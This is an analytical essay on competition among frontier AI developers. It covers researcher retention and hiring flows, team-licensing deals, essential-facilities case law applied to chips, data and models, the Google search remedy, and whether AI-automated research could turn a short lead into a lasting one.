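DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, so its position has worsened considerably. The ratio also makes retention look better at companies that are growing fast. If a company's staff grow by a fraction *g* in a year and it hires *r* people for each one who leaves, departures equal *g*/(*r* − 1) of its starting staff. Zeki puts average annual growth since 2022 at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. If both grew at those rates in 2025, departures equalled about 7% of starting staff at Anthropic and about 21% at OpenAI. Anthropic's rate is still much lower, but 7% is ordinary for engineers at large technology companies.

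Anthropic's ability to keep its staff has also had little time to be tested. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that its median employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. Staff also had a strong financial reason to stay until the company's flotation in November, which made many of them millionaires. Palazzolo asks in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether they will stay now. Unvested shares do not keep everyone from leaving. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over AI safety two months before any of his shares vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

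Anthropic's seven co-founders have another reason to remain. According to the company's prospectus, they jointly control an entity that has 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. Mowshowitz reads the arrangement as passing control to an independent trust once enough of them leave.

### Hiring a team without buying the company

A large company can also hire a whole team at once. It recruits a start-up's leaders and key researchers and pays to license the start-up's technology, while the start-up continues to exist. The licence fee can repay the start-up's investors.

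These deals can avoid the usual merger review. American law requires companies to notify the authorities before large purchases of shares or assets. An exclusive licence generally counts as an asset, but non-exclusive licences and job offers generally do not.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that acquiring the team and its know-how amounted to a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. Germany's competition authority also thought such a deal could count as a merger, but found that it couldn't intervene because Inflection did too little business in Germany. The European Commission dropped its review after the EU's highest court ruled, in a different case,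 that national authorities could not refer deals to the Commission if they had no power to review those deals themselves.

Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in August 2024 for a licence from Character.AI and the return of its co-founder Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the US Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the deal to avoid a formal merger review. In July 2025 Google spent about $2.4 billion on a similar deal with the coding company Windsurf, which OpenAI had been planning to buy. Google got Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company.

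The British decision matters most for future cases, because a company can no longer avoid review there just by leaving a start-up's legal entity behind. But clearing a deal involving one weak target does little to discourage a series of such deals, each too small to matter alone.

When a company buys a business outright, Californian law lets it stop the selling founders from competing. A company that only hires the founders, as these deals do, may not be able to stop them. Shazeer went on to co-lead Google's Gemini models, then left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after the deal.

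### Where the leavers go

Most people who leave a leading developer do not start a company. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki. Pay attracts them, and so does compute, because a researcher with more chips can test more ideas. The company with more chips also gains more from each idea. A method that makes training and inference 1% cheaper is worth $100 million a year to a developer that spends $10 billion a year on compute, but only $1 million to one that spends $100 million.

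The richest companies can outbid smaller ones, but several of them are bidding against each other. DeepMind has Google's money and chips and has still lost people to less wealthy rivals. Meta has paid some of the highest known prices for researchers without taking the lead. So far, researchers' moves between companies have helped keep a handful of developers close together, while making it harder for anyone else to join them.

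A leader that tries to stop its methods from spreading may drive away the people who know them. In 2025 DeepMind introduced tougher reviews of its research papers and a six-month delay for some sensitive ones, to keep competitors from benefiting. Zeki's researchers think this may have made DeepMind less attractive to scientists who want to publish. DeepMind's problems keeping staff also had other causes, including its shift from open-ended research to products and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies were listed.

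### When AI systems do more of the research

If AI systems run most of the experiments, fewer people need to understand a method. If three people understand it instead of 30, and each still has a 9% chance of leaving within a year, the chance that all of them stay for the year rises from 6% to about 75%. Matching a $50 million offer to each of them would cost $150 million instead of $1.5 billion.

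A developer could also expand its research by using AI systems as researchers, without having to recruit and retain more people. Adding these systems would mainly take more chips, and rivals couldn't hire them away. Competitors would then lose much of the protection they now get from researchers changing jobs. According to Axios, some human researchers already expect their bargaining power to shrink and are moving while their skills still command a premium.

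Automation might instead help small groups of departing employees. The long-serving Google scientist Jeff Dean and three colleagues founded Discovery Loop in August 2026 and plan to begin by automating machine-learning research. Dean (2026) writes in *Our Seed Round* that the company's 43 people have run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops and are at least ten times as productive per person as teams elsewhere. He doesn't explain how the company, then only a few months old, measured productivity. If he is even partly right, a newcomer no longer needs thousands of staff.

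Discovery Loop would still need compute. Its $1.2 billion would have paid for about three weeks of Anthropic's research spending at the rate of the first half of 2026. It also plans to use frontier AI models in its research. If it has to buy access to them, a leading developer could withhold its best research model.

Automated research also has a security weakness, because a thief who copies the model and its experiment logs could get nearly all of a method, not just the part a departing researcher remembers. The few people who still understood the whole system would be extremely valuable to a rival, even if most other researchers had become easier to replace.

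## Could a court make a dominant developer share?

A newcomer that cannot buy, build or hire what it needs could ask a court to make the leader share it, but would probably lose under current law. American and European courts both start from the rule that even a dominant company may choose whom it deals with. The US Supreme Court stated the American version in 1919, in a case about the soap maker Colgate, but limited it to companies that do not intend to create or maintain a monopoly.

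Courts have since made exceptions. The best-known exception applies to essential facilities, which are inputs that a monopolist controls and that rivals need but cannot reasonably duplicate.

### The American cases

By the early twentieth century, a group of railroad companies called the Terminal Railroad Association had bought two bridges and a ferry company at St. Louis, which gave it control of every Mississippi crossing there. The government asked the Supreme Court to break up the group. In 1912 the Court instead ordered it to let competing railroads use the crossings on fair terms. The companies had to negotiate those terms themselves or face a break-up (Guggenberger 2021, *The Essential Facilities Doctrine in the Digital Economy*).

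In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), several towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas wanted to replace their electricity company, Otter Tail, with their own local networks. The company refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry other producers' power to them over its transmission lines. The Supreme Court held that it had illegally used its control of the lines to keep its monopoly in those towns.

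Neither decision used the phrase "essential facility". An appeals court first relied on the doctrine by name in 1977, in a dispute over whether a second professional football team could use Washington's stadium. The court added that an owner does not have to share a facility if sharing would be impractical or would prevent the owner from serving its own customers adequately.

In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), another appeals court set out a general test. MCI sold long-distance calls, but it needed AT&T's local telephone networks to reach its customers, and AT&T refused to connect it. The court ruled for MCI on this point and said that a company seeking access must prove four things:

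1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor its use.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

The same court later read the fourth condition as covering any legitimate business reason for refusing.

In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado. For years the company had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then demanded a larger share of the revenue, ended the arrangement, and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at full retail price. The rival's market share fell from 20.5% to 11% in four years. The company had given up profitable sales to hurt a competitor and had no good business reason to do it. The Court said it did not need the essential facilities doctrine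 to uphold the verdict.

*Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) made such claims much harder to win. A 1996 law required local telephone companies to share their networks with newcomers. A customer of one newcomer sued Verizon for handling rivals' orders badly. The Supreme Court dismissed the claim and described *Aspen* as "at or near the outer boundary" of what the law forbids. Unlike the ski company, Verizon had not given up a profitable business it had entered voluntarily. The Court also said it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and did not need to accept or reject it here, because regulators could already order Verizon to give access.

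Only lower courts therefore still use the four-part test. An American company that is denied access today has a better chance in court if the monopolist used to supply it and lost money by stopping.

### The European cases

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has accepted more claims of this kind. In the 1980s, the broadcasters serving Ireland each published a weekly guide to their own programmes. They refused to license their listings to Magill, which wanted to sell a guide covering every channel. The Court ruled in 1995 that their copyright did not excuse the refusal. It reasoned that nobody else had the listings, viewers wanted the new guide, and the broadcasters were keeping the market for weekly guides to themselves without justification.

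*Bronner* (1998) set strict conditions for access. The publisher Mediaprint had nearly half of Austria's daily newspaper circulation and ran the only nationwide home-delivery service. Oscar Bronner, whose newspaper had under 4%, wanted to pay to use it. The Court said that Mediaprint would have to share only if its refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from Bronner's paper, had no objective justification, and concerned a service that was indispensable to his business. Bronner could sell through the post, shops and kiosks instead. He also had to show that a second delivery network would lose money even for a newspaper with a circulation like Mediaprint's, rather than just at his own small circulation.

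*IMS Health* (2004) concerned a map that divided Germany into 1,860 zones for reporting sales of medicines. Drug companies relied on the map, and a competitor of the map's owner wanted to use it. The Court said that refusing to license a copyright is illegal if the work is indispensable and the refusal blocks a new product that customers want, lacks justification and eliminates all competition in a market. A competitor that only wanted to copy the owner's product would not be entitled to a license.

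The EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, applied a looser test in *Microsoft* (2007). Microsoft had withheld technical information that rivals' servers needed to work smoothly with Windows computers. The General Court ruled that a refusal to share could be illegal if it held back technical progress, even if no one could identify a particular new product it had blocked. It also ruled that regulators could act when a refusal put effective competition at risk, without waiting for rivals to disappear.

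The most useful precedent for AI may be the *Android Auto* ruling of 2025. The energy company Enel wanted its app for finding electric-car chargers to work on Android Auto, Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it about €102 million. Enel did not strictly need Android Auto, since drivers could still use the app on their phones. The Court of Justice held that this did not matter, because Google had built the system for outside companies to use too. Google could still charge a fair price for access, and it could refuse if access was technically impossible or would endanger the system's security.

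In Europe, then, if a dominant company built a facility for its own business and refuses outright to open it to rivals, a court can generally make it share only if the facility is indispensable to them. This requirement doesn't apply if the company built the facility for others too or, under a 2021 ruling about Slovak Telekom, if it already gives rivals access but on unfair terms.

### Chips and cloud capacity

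The table applies the main parts of these tests to what an AI developer needs.

| Input | Does one company control it? | Can rivals duplicate it? | Could the owner share it? | Effect of a refusal today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud capacity | No, except at a few stages of chipmaking | Yes, but slowly | Yes, by giving up capacity | Delay and higher costs |
| Training data | No, though Google has unusually good access to web pages | Mostly | Yes, if copyright allows | Probably small |
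| User data | Each developer controls its own | Partly, with substitutes | Yes, with privacy protections | Small for chatbots, unclear for agents |
| Access to a model | Each developer controls its own | Yes, usually within months | Yes, developers already sell it | Serious for an application built around one model |
| Model weights | Each developer controls its own | Yes, at great expense | Yes, but irreversibly | Rivals train their own models |

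So many companies rent out computing capacity that an essential facilities claim against any one of them would fail. ASML and TSMC are much harder to replace, but neither has a reason to shut a developer out.

Even if only one cloud company were left, *Bronner* would require a newcomer seeking access to show that building another set of data centres would be unprofitable for a company as large as the owner. Showing that it could not afford to build them itself would not be enough, so the doctrine offers little to the small companies that most need help.

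Compute is also harder to share than a telephone network with spare capacity, because a chip training one developer's model cannot train another's at the same time. In a shortage, a judge would have to decide whose work to interrupt. The cloud company could argue that it needs the chips for its existing customers, a defense the 1977 stadium ruling allows.

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX resemble the joint ski ticket. If SpaceX used its right to end them at short notice and left the chips idle, Anthropic could argue that SpaceX had sacrificed profit to hurt a competitor. But SpaceX has no monopoly in compute, and it would probably use the chips for its own models or rent them to someone else, which are both ordinary business reasons for ending the agreements.

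### Training data and user data

Newcomers can collect public text and license much of the rest, so few datasets are essential. Google's access to web pages is the most serious exception. Website owners let in its crawler, the program that copies pages for its search index, because otherwise they would disappear from Google's results. Jing (2026) argues in *Google Isn't Competing in AI on a Level Field* that this dependence lets Google acquire content for AI cheaply while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have to compete for it. Google introduced an opt-out from AI training in 2023, but Jing says it did not really separate AI from search.

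An order to share would not fit this problem well, because publishers, not Google, own the pages. Letting publishers refuse AI uses without losing their place in search would make more sense. Publishers have sued, so far without success. Singh (2026), in *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI*, reports that between March and September 2026 a federal judge in Washington dismissed three antitrust cases over uncompensated use of their content. The judge rejected the publishers' particular legal theories, and Singh thinks a government case about Google's power as a buyer of content would avoid many of the same obstacles.

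A claim like Magill's would be stronger if a leading developer bought exclusive rights to data that had no substitute. For example, it might buy the only large archive of scans for a rare disease and then refuse to license it to companies that wanted to build a different diagnostic product.

The case for making a developer share user data is weaker at present. Anthropic reached the frontier without OpenAI's store of conversations, so that store was evidently not indispensable. Records of agents at work might become indispensable if one company's agents did most of the world's accounting or programming. A court would then want evidence that rivals had tried simulated users and bought what data they could, and had still fallen behind. Copying the records would cost little, but they would contain customers' secrets.

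### Access to models and their weights

Developers already sell access to their models through programming interfaces, so sharing is feasible. But most claims for forced access would fail because customers have alternatives. If Anthropic cut off a maker of coding tools, the toolmaker could switch to OpenAI, Google or an open-weight model, though switching might be expensive.

If one developer became dominant, the *Android Auto* ruling would help application companies in Europe. A programming interface, like Android Auto, is built for outsiders to use, so a company refused access might not have to prove that access was indispensable. The developer would have to justify the refusal, for example by citing the risk that customers would use the model for hacking. In the United States, the application company's best precedent would be *Aspen*, especially if the developer had supplied the company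 profitably for years and then refused to sell to it even at the public price.

Rival developers would gain less from these precedents. They would want to train their own models on the dominant model's answers or use it for research, but a court could order the developer to sell access and still let it forbid both uses.

The leader may not sell its most valuable model to anyone. Verizon won partly because it did not otherwise offer the disputed services to the public, and an American court would probably treat a model used only for the developer's own research the same way. A European court would probably apply the strict *Bronner* conditions, because the developer had built the model for itself.

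A developer ordered to share its weights could copy them to a rival in hours, but if an appeals court later reversed the order, the rival would still have what it had learned from them. Rivals don't need the leader's weights while they can train comparable models within months. Rivals that wanted the weights only to sell the same service would also struggle to meet the new-product condition in *IMS Health*.

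### Why talent does not fit

A court can't make a dominant developer share its researchers the way it might make a company open a facility to rivals. The developer doesn't control them, because they can resign and join a competitor. A researcher also can't work full-time for two developers at once, and courts don't order people to work for an employer they haven't chosen. But a court can help rivals hire researchers by refusing to enforce non-compete agreements.

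### What would make a claim succeed

Almost every layer of the AI industry has several suppliers, so a legal case for forced sharing usually lacks a monopolist. That would change if one developer stayed far ahead for several generations of models, rivals with similar budgets tried and failed to catch up, and open-weight models fell too far behind to serve as substitutes. The developer would also have to refuse access to competitors.

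How long the leading developer stayed ahead of its rivals would matter more than the size of its lead on a benchmark. Suppose businesses will pay for an accounting agent only if it completes 95% of jobs without help, and one developer's model is the first to reach that rate. If the developer refuses to supply a company that sells accounting agents, and rivals reach 95% four months later, the company loses four months of sales. If no rival has reached 95% after three years, the company has no business without the leader's model.

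Mergers could have a similar effect on compute. If they left Google as the only large company renting out advanced chips, while it also sold its own frontier model, its refusal to supply another developer would look much more like the case of the St. Louis bridges. A court would still have to find that no company of Google's size could profitably build an alternative.

### Forced sharing in the Google search case

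A court can also order a company to share as a remedy for breaking another rule, without finding that it owns an essential facility. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search through exclusive deals with companies such as Apple. The deals strengthened a data loop by bringing Google more queries to learn from. In September 2025, Mehta ordered Google to share some of its data and search results. He refused to order the sale of the Chrome browser, or a possible later sale of Android, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025).

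The government had sued in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, but Mehta extended the remedy to AI companies. He wrote in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that he wanted to ensure "Google's dominance in search does not carry over into the GenAI space". The table gives the main terms of the court's *Final Judgment* (2025).

| What Google must provide | Price | Limits |
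|---|---|---|
| A list of the web addresses in its search index, with crawl dates and spam scores | Marginal cost | Does not include the text of the pages |
| User data behind two of its search models | Marginal cost | At least two releases, with privacy protections |
| Live search results | No worse than other customers get | Five-year licence, covering at most 40% of a company's US queries in the first year and fewer later |
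| Live search advertisements | No worse than other customers get | Five-year licence |

Google doesn't have to hand over its algorithms or its finished language models. To qualify for what Google must share, an AI company needs a product, or plans for one, that answers questions on a wide range of topics. It also has to meet security standards, pose no risk to national security and plan to compete in, or with, the markets for search or search advertising. It must renew its certification every year, which Mehta expected to be easy for OpenAI. A company that sells only a coding agent probably would not qualify.

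These terms would improve an AI company's search more than its models. The company may use the shared user data to improve its products, but it cannot train large language models on the live results, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. The judgment also covers only queries from human users, not "synthetic queries". If an agent searches the web dozens of times to complete one task, few of those searches might qualify.

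The falling cap on live results is meant to keep companies from depending on Google permanently. A company that sends 100 million queries a year can get Google's results for up to 40 million of them at first, but must rely more on its own search engine as the cap falls. The judgment also bars Google from requiring phone makers to install its Gemini app in order to license its app store, and limits default-placement deals to one year.

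The sharing order lasts six years from February 2026, but both sides have appealed. In January, Google asked Mehta to postpone the data sharing, arguing that it might expose trade secrets that Google could never recover, according to Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). Google did not ask him to delay the one-year limit on contracts, PYMNTS reported. The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeals in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). Mehta refused the postponement in May because the sharing was "still months away", according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026), but he left Google free to ask again.

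Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026. They still disagree about how to carry out the order. Google has told Mehta that the enforcers are demanding more than he intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

The case shows that an American court is willing to order a technology company to give valuable data to AI rivals. It is a much weaker precedent against a developer that became dominant through better research. Google had to share because it had broken the law, and Mehta designed the remedy to take away its illegal gains. A leading AI developer would run the same risk if it protected its position with exclusive contracts.

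### Should courts revive the doctrine?

Guggenberger argues that courts should make dominant firms share, mainly to open up online platforms. From the 1970s, American judges increasingly followed the Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers who doubted that intervention would improve markets. One of its arguments was that a monopolist has little reason to exclude an efficient customer, because it can already take the monopoly profit through the price of the input it sells.

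Suppose programmers will pay $100 a month for a coding tool, and supplying the AI model behind it costs the leader $40. The other costs of running the tool are $30 for the leader and $20 for an outside company. The leader makes $30 from each programmer who uses its own tool. If it instead sells the outside company access for $80, it makes $40 per programmer, so it should be willing to supply its more efficient rival.

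Guggenberger thinks courts have turned this exception into a rule. It fails, for example, when a toolmaker might use its customers and their data to build a competing model. The leader could then be better off giving up $10 a month per programmer to prevent that. The risk is greatest when the toolmaker is successful, which is also when its exclusion would hurt customers most.

The Supreme Court's main worry in *Trinko* was that forced sharing would discourage investment. Suppose a developer can spend $10 billion on research with a 50% chance of producing a much better model. If a successful model would earn $30 billion, the developer expects to gain $5 billion and goes ahead. If it expects a court to make it share the model for almost nothing, cutting those earnings to $15 billion, it expects to lose $2.5 billion and drops the project.

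A fee could solve this problem if it were large enough. Rivals would need to pay at least $5 billion in total for the developer to break even on average. A judge who saw only a successful project, which had cost $10 billion and earned $15 billion, might overlook the chance that the research could have failed and conclude that no fee was necessary.

*Trinko* also warned against making courts "central planners" that set prices and other terms. An order to share can lead to a dispute over price. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to disclose technical information, and in 2008 it fined the company €899 million for having charged too much for that information. Mehta cited *Trinko* on the danger of imposing duties that a court cannot supervise, and wrote that he was "wary" of becoming a referee over details. He created a committee of five experts to help the government enforce the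 judgment.

Guggenberger considers such practical objections exaggerated. They are weaker for access to a model that already has a public price, since a court could require the developer to sell to everyone on the same terms. The court could also follow the Terminal Railroad decision and make the companies negotiate under threat of a harsher remedy. Neither method works as well for weights or a private research model, which have no market price and represent much of what the developer's research has produced. The case for reviving the doctrine is therefore stronger for companies that build on frontier models than for those that want to build rival models.

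Some critics of monopoly want more than sharing, which leaves the dominant company intact and can turn its rivals into its customers. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026), Vaheesan complains that the judges in the search case and a separate advertising case both left Google with its "dangerous competitive weapons". Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton blames the enforcers more. In an interview for Hendrix's *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (2026), he says they lacked the engineering evidence to answer Google's argument that separating its systems was nearly impossible. Enforcers would need engineering evidence of their own in an AI case, because the developer's engineers would know most about whether it could share safely.

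### Lawsuits and model generations

MCI sued AT&T in 1974 and won its appeal in 1983. Sun Microsystems complained about Microsoft in 1998, and the General Court ruled in 2007. Enel asked for access to Android Auto more than six years before the Court of Justice ruled. The Google search case has also lasted more than six years.

If a new generation of models arrives every four months, 18 generations would arrive during a six-year case. An order to share a particular model would be worthless by the end. A useful order would have to cover the developer's later models too, as the Google judgment covers successors to Google's current products, and the court would have to supervise technology that did not exist at the trial.

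Temporary orders are quicker but can fail. In July 2001 the European Commission ordered IMS Health to license its map while the investigation continued. A court suspended the order within weeks, and the Commission later withdrew it. Regulation can avoid some of the delay by imposing duties in advance, but companies can also challenge those duties in court. Google has appealed against a European order under the Digital Markets Act to share search data, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*.

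Stucke and Ezrachi argue that cases lasting years come too late to restore competition, and that keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it. If a developer's lead lasts only a few months, rivals will catch up long before a court rules. An order could still come in time to affect a lead that lasts many years, but only if some rivals have survived long enough to use what the developer is made to share.

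## Could AI research done by AI make a short lead permanent?

Human researchers have mostly set the pace of AI research so far, and developers have overtaken one another every few weeks or months. AI systems are now taking over parts of that research. If each model helps to build a better successor, each advance could speed up the next. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it could produce an "intelligence explosion".

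AI can do AI research to varying degrees. When an engineer uses an AI agent to write code for a training run, AI is already doing a small part of the work. At the other extreme, AI systems would choose the experiments, run them, interpret the results and train the next model, while people supplied only goals and chips.

### How three months become thirty

Suppose two developers progress at the same speed and one is three months ahead. The leader reaches the point where AI systems can do nearly all of its research, which then runs ten times faster. In the three months before the follower gets there, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in thirty months at the old pace, about the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The follower is still three months behind on the calendar, but the gap in capability is ten times as large.

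Then the follower crosses the threshold and speeds up too. If both developers keep working at ten times the old speed, the gap stays at thirty months of ordinary progress. More generally, if a developer's research speed depends only on how good its own AI is, the follower retraces the leader's path three months later. It always lacks the leader's last three months of progress, an amount that grows if research keeps accelerating and shrinks if research slows.

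The table varies the example. All gaps are in months of progress at the old pace.

| What happens | Gap when the follower reaches the threshold | Gap a year after the leader reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer runs at ten times the old speed after the threshold | 30 | 30 |
| The speed then doubles every six months | 36 | 101 |
| New ideas get harder to find, so the speed halves every six months | 25 | 9 |
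| A shortage of compute limits the speed-up to twofold | 6 | 6 |
| The follower's weaker AI already makes its research five times faster | 6 | 6 |

The last row is probably the most realistic correction to the original example. A developer three months behind has AI nearly as good as the leader's, so it should already get much of the same speed-up. The gap reaches thirty months only if AI is of little help with research until it reaches the threshold.

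A follower that repeats the leader's steps can also still overtake it. Even in the second row, the follower would catch up if the leader's research stopped for three months. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to use it to gain something the follower could not get later, such as most of the available chips.

### How much research has sped up

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where staff of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways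 of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, perhaps because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than theirs.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply well to messier work.

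METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that evidence. Anthropic explained that the confidential details it removed might help competitors move faster. If that is the real reason, Anthropic believes its rivals could use the information, so they must be able to copy at least some of its advantage.

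Anthropic's prospectus also suggests that automated research is close. Cotra (2026) quotes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as saying that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its own safety policy. That threshold is met when overall progress is running, or about to run, at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already passed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed a separate early-warning threshold.

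In Mowshowitz's reading, the core business plan in the prospectus is "closing the loop", meaning full recursive self-improvement. A company selling shares gains when investors believe a breakthrough is near, so the prospectus is not neutral evidence that the plan will work.

### OpenAI's pretraining data

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave each of those tokens a probability of 1 would score zero.

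In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR researchers analysed OpenAI's test results for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5 (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). They found that log-perplexity on internal OpenAI code, which was kept out of training, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. The acceleration is surprising because, by the usual scaling laws, each further reduction should be harder to achieve than the last.

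The sevenfold ratio between the new pace and the old needn't mean that AI did the research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model behind the first jump, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have trained several larger models in quick succession with compute it already had. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have very similar scores, though they were almost three years apart. The old pace was therefore unusually slow, which makes the ratio larger than it would be against a period of steady improvement.

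Pretraining is also only part of training a model. The later stages, which teach a model to reason and use tools, produced most of OpenAI's gains between 2023 and late 2025. Broader capability indices did not show the same break in 2026. METR researchers have since hypothesized that models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

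Even with its redactions, the Anthropic study is better evidence of research by AI than the OpenAI data, because METR could investigate causes inside the company. Doubling the pace of progress would make a three-month lead equal to about six months of progress at the ordinary pace.

### What could hold research back

Cotra estimates that researchers must already be working about ten times faster for Anthropic's overall progress to have doubled. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In the simplest model, which gives labour and experiment compute equal weight,

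rate of discovery = √(labour × experiment compute)

Tripling the rate of discovery with the same number of chips therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty in the estimates, which gives a range of four to nine times. She then raises the figure to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

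By the same arithmetic, a tenfold increase in overall progress looks unlikely without more chips. Algorithms would have to improve about 15 to 19 times as fast, which would take more than 200 times as much labour. Cotra nonetheless draws a more dramatic conclusion, because millions of copies of an AI system could supply that much labour and each improvement makes the next system more useful. A simple extrapolation of that compounding leads to superintelligence within a year, but only if AI labour grows fast enough to make up for both harder problems and the shortage of chips.

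Training runs also cause delays. According to gw, outsiders estimate that a developer's largest runs usually take three to four months. A leader that used its three months to make thirty months of discoveries might have time for only one such run before the follower arrived. It could apply some discoveries to existing models in the later stages of training, but it could not test each one at full scale and build on the result.

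Data may matter more than algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. AI can also help collect and filter data, so this doesn't necessarily limit automated research. But every gain they measured came from material that a rival could also download. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, and Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about three million times as many, so the balance may be different at the frontier.

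Progress may also remain uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* traces an earlier acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but one of its four measures showed no acceleration. That test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. If AI gets better at research only where a program can check the answer, people will still have to choose which problems are worth solving.

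Some researchers expect these obstacles to matter for a long time. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel hosted in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. A slower transition would give followers more time to copy each step, but a 20% chance of a fast one is too high to ignore when the result might be irreversible.

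### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

Even if automated research never takes off, a leader might turn a temporary advantage into a permanent one by earning more and investing the proceeds. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for RAND, models both possibilities. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower cannot restore the balance soon enough to matter. The model covers two economies, such as the United States and China, and assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task.

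Sytsma tracks the leader's advantage in technology (*T*), in how widely the economy uses AI (*D*, for deployment) and in hardware (*H*). The income gap (*Y*) follows from these and from the gap in other capital. All the gaps are logarithms of ratios, so zero means equality. With simpler symbols than Sytsma's, the yearly changes are

change in *T* = *b* × *D* − *f* × *T*

change in *D* = *r* × *T* − *g* × *D*

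change in *H* = *m* × *Y* − *j* × *H*

Using AI more widely yields experience that improves the technology, at a rate *b*. Better technology leads to wider use, at a rate *r*. Higher income pays for more hardware, at a rate *m*. But imitation and catch-up investment shrink each gap, at rates *f*, *g* and *j*. The model represents an intelligence explosion as a negative *f*, which means that a lead in technology grows on its own.

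The leader also starts with a temporary boost in all three areas. If *D* exceeds *H*, the leader wants to use more AI than its chips can run. An extra term then lowers *D* towards *H*, and *H* replaces *D* in the first equation, because an economy learns only from the systems it runs.

There are four cases, depending on whether chips are scarce and how quickly investment in other capital responds to higher productivity.

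| | Chips are plentiful | Chips are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| **Capital adjusts quickly** | The gaps close if *f* × *g* > *b* × *r* | The gaps close if *f* × (*j* − *m*) > *b* × *m* |
| **Capital adjusts slowly** | Same test, but incomes move apart more slowly | Technology, hardware and capital must settle down together, with no simple test |

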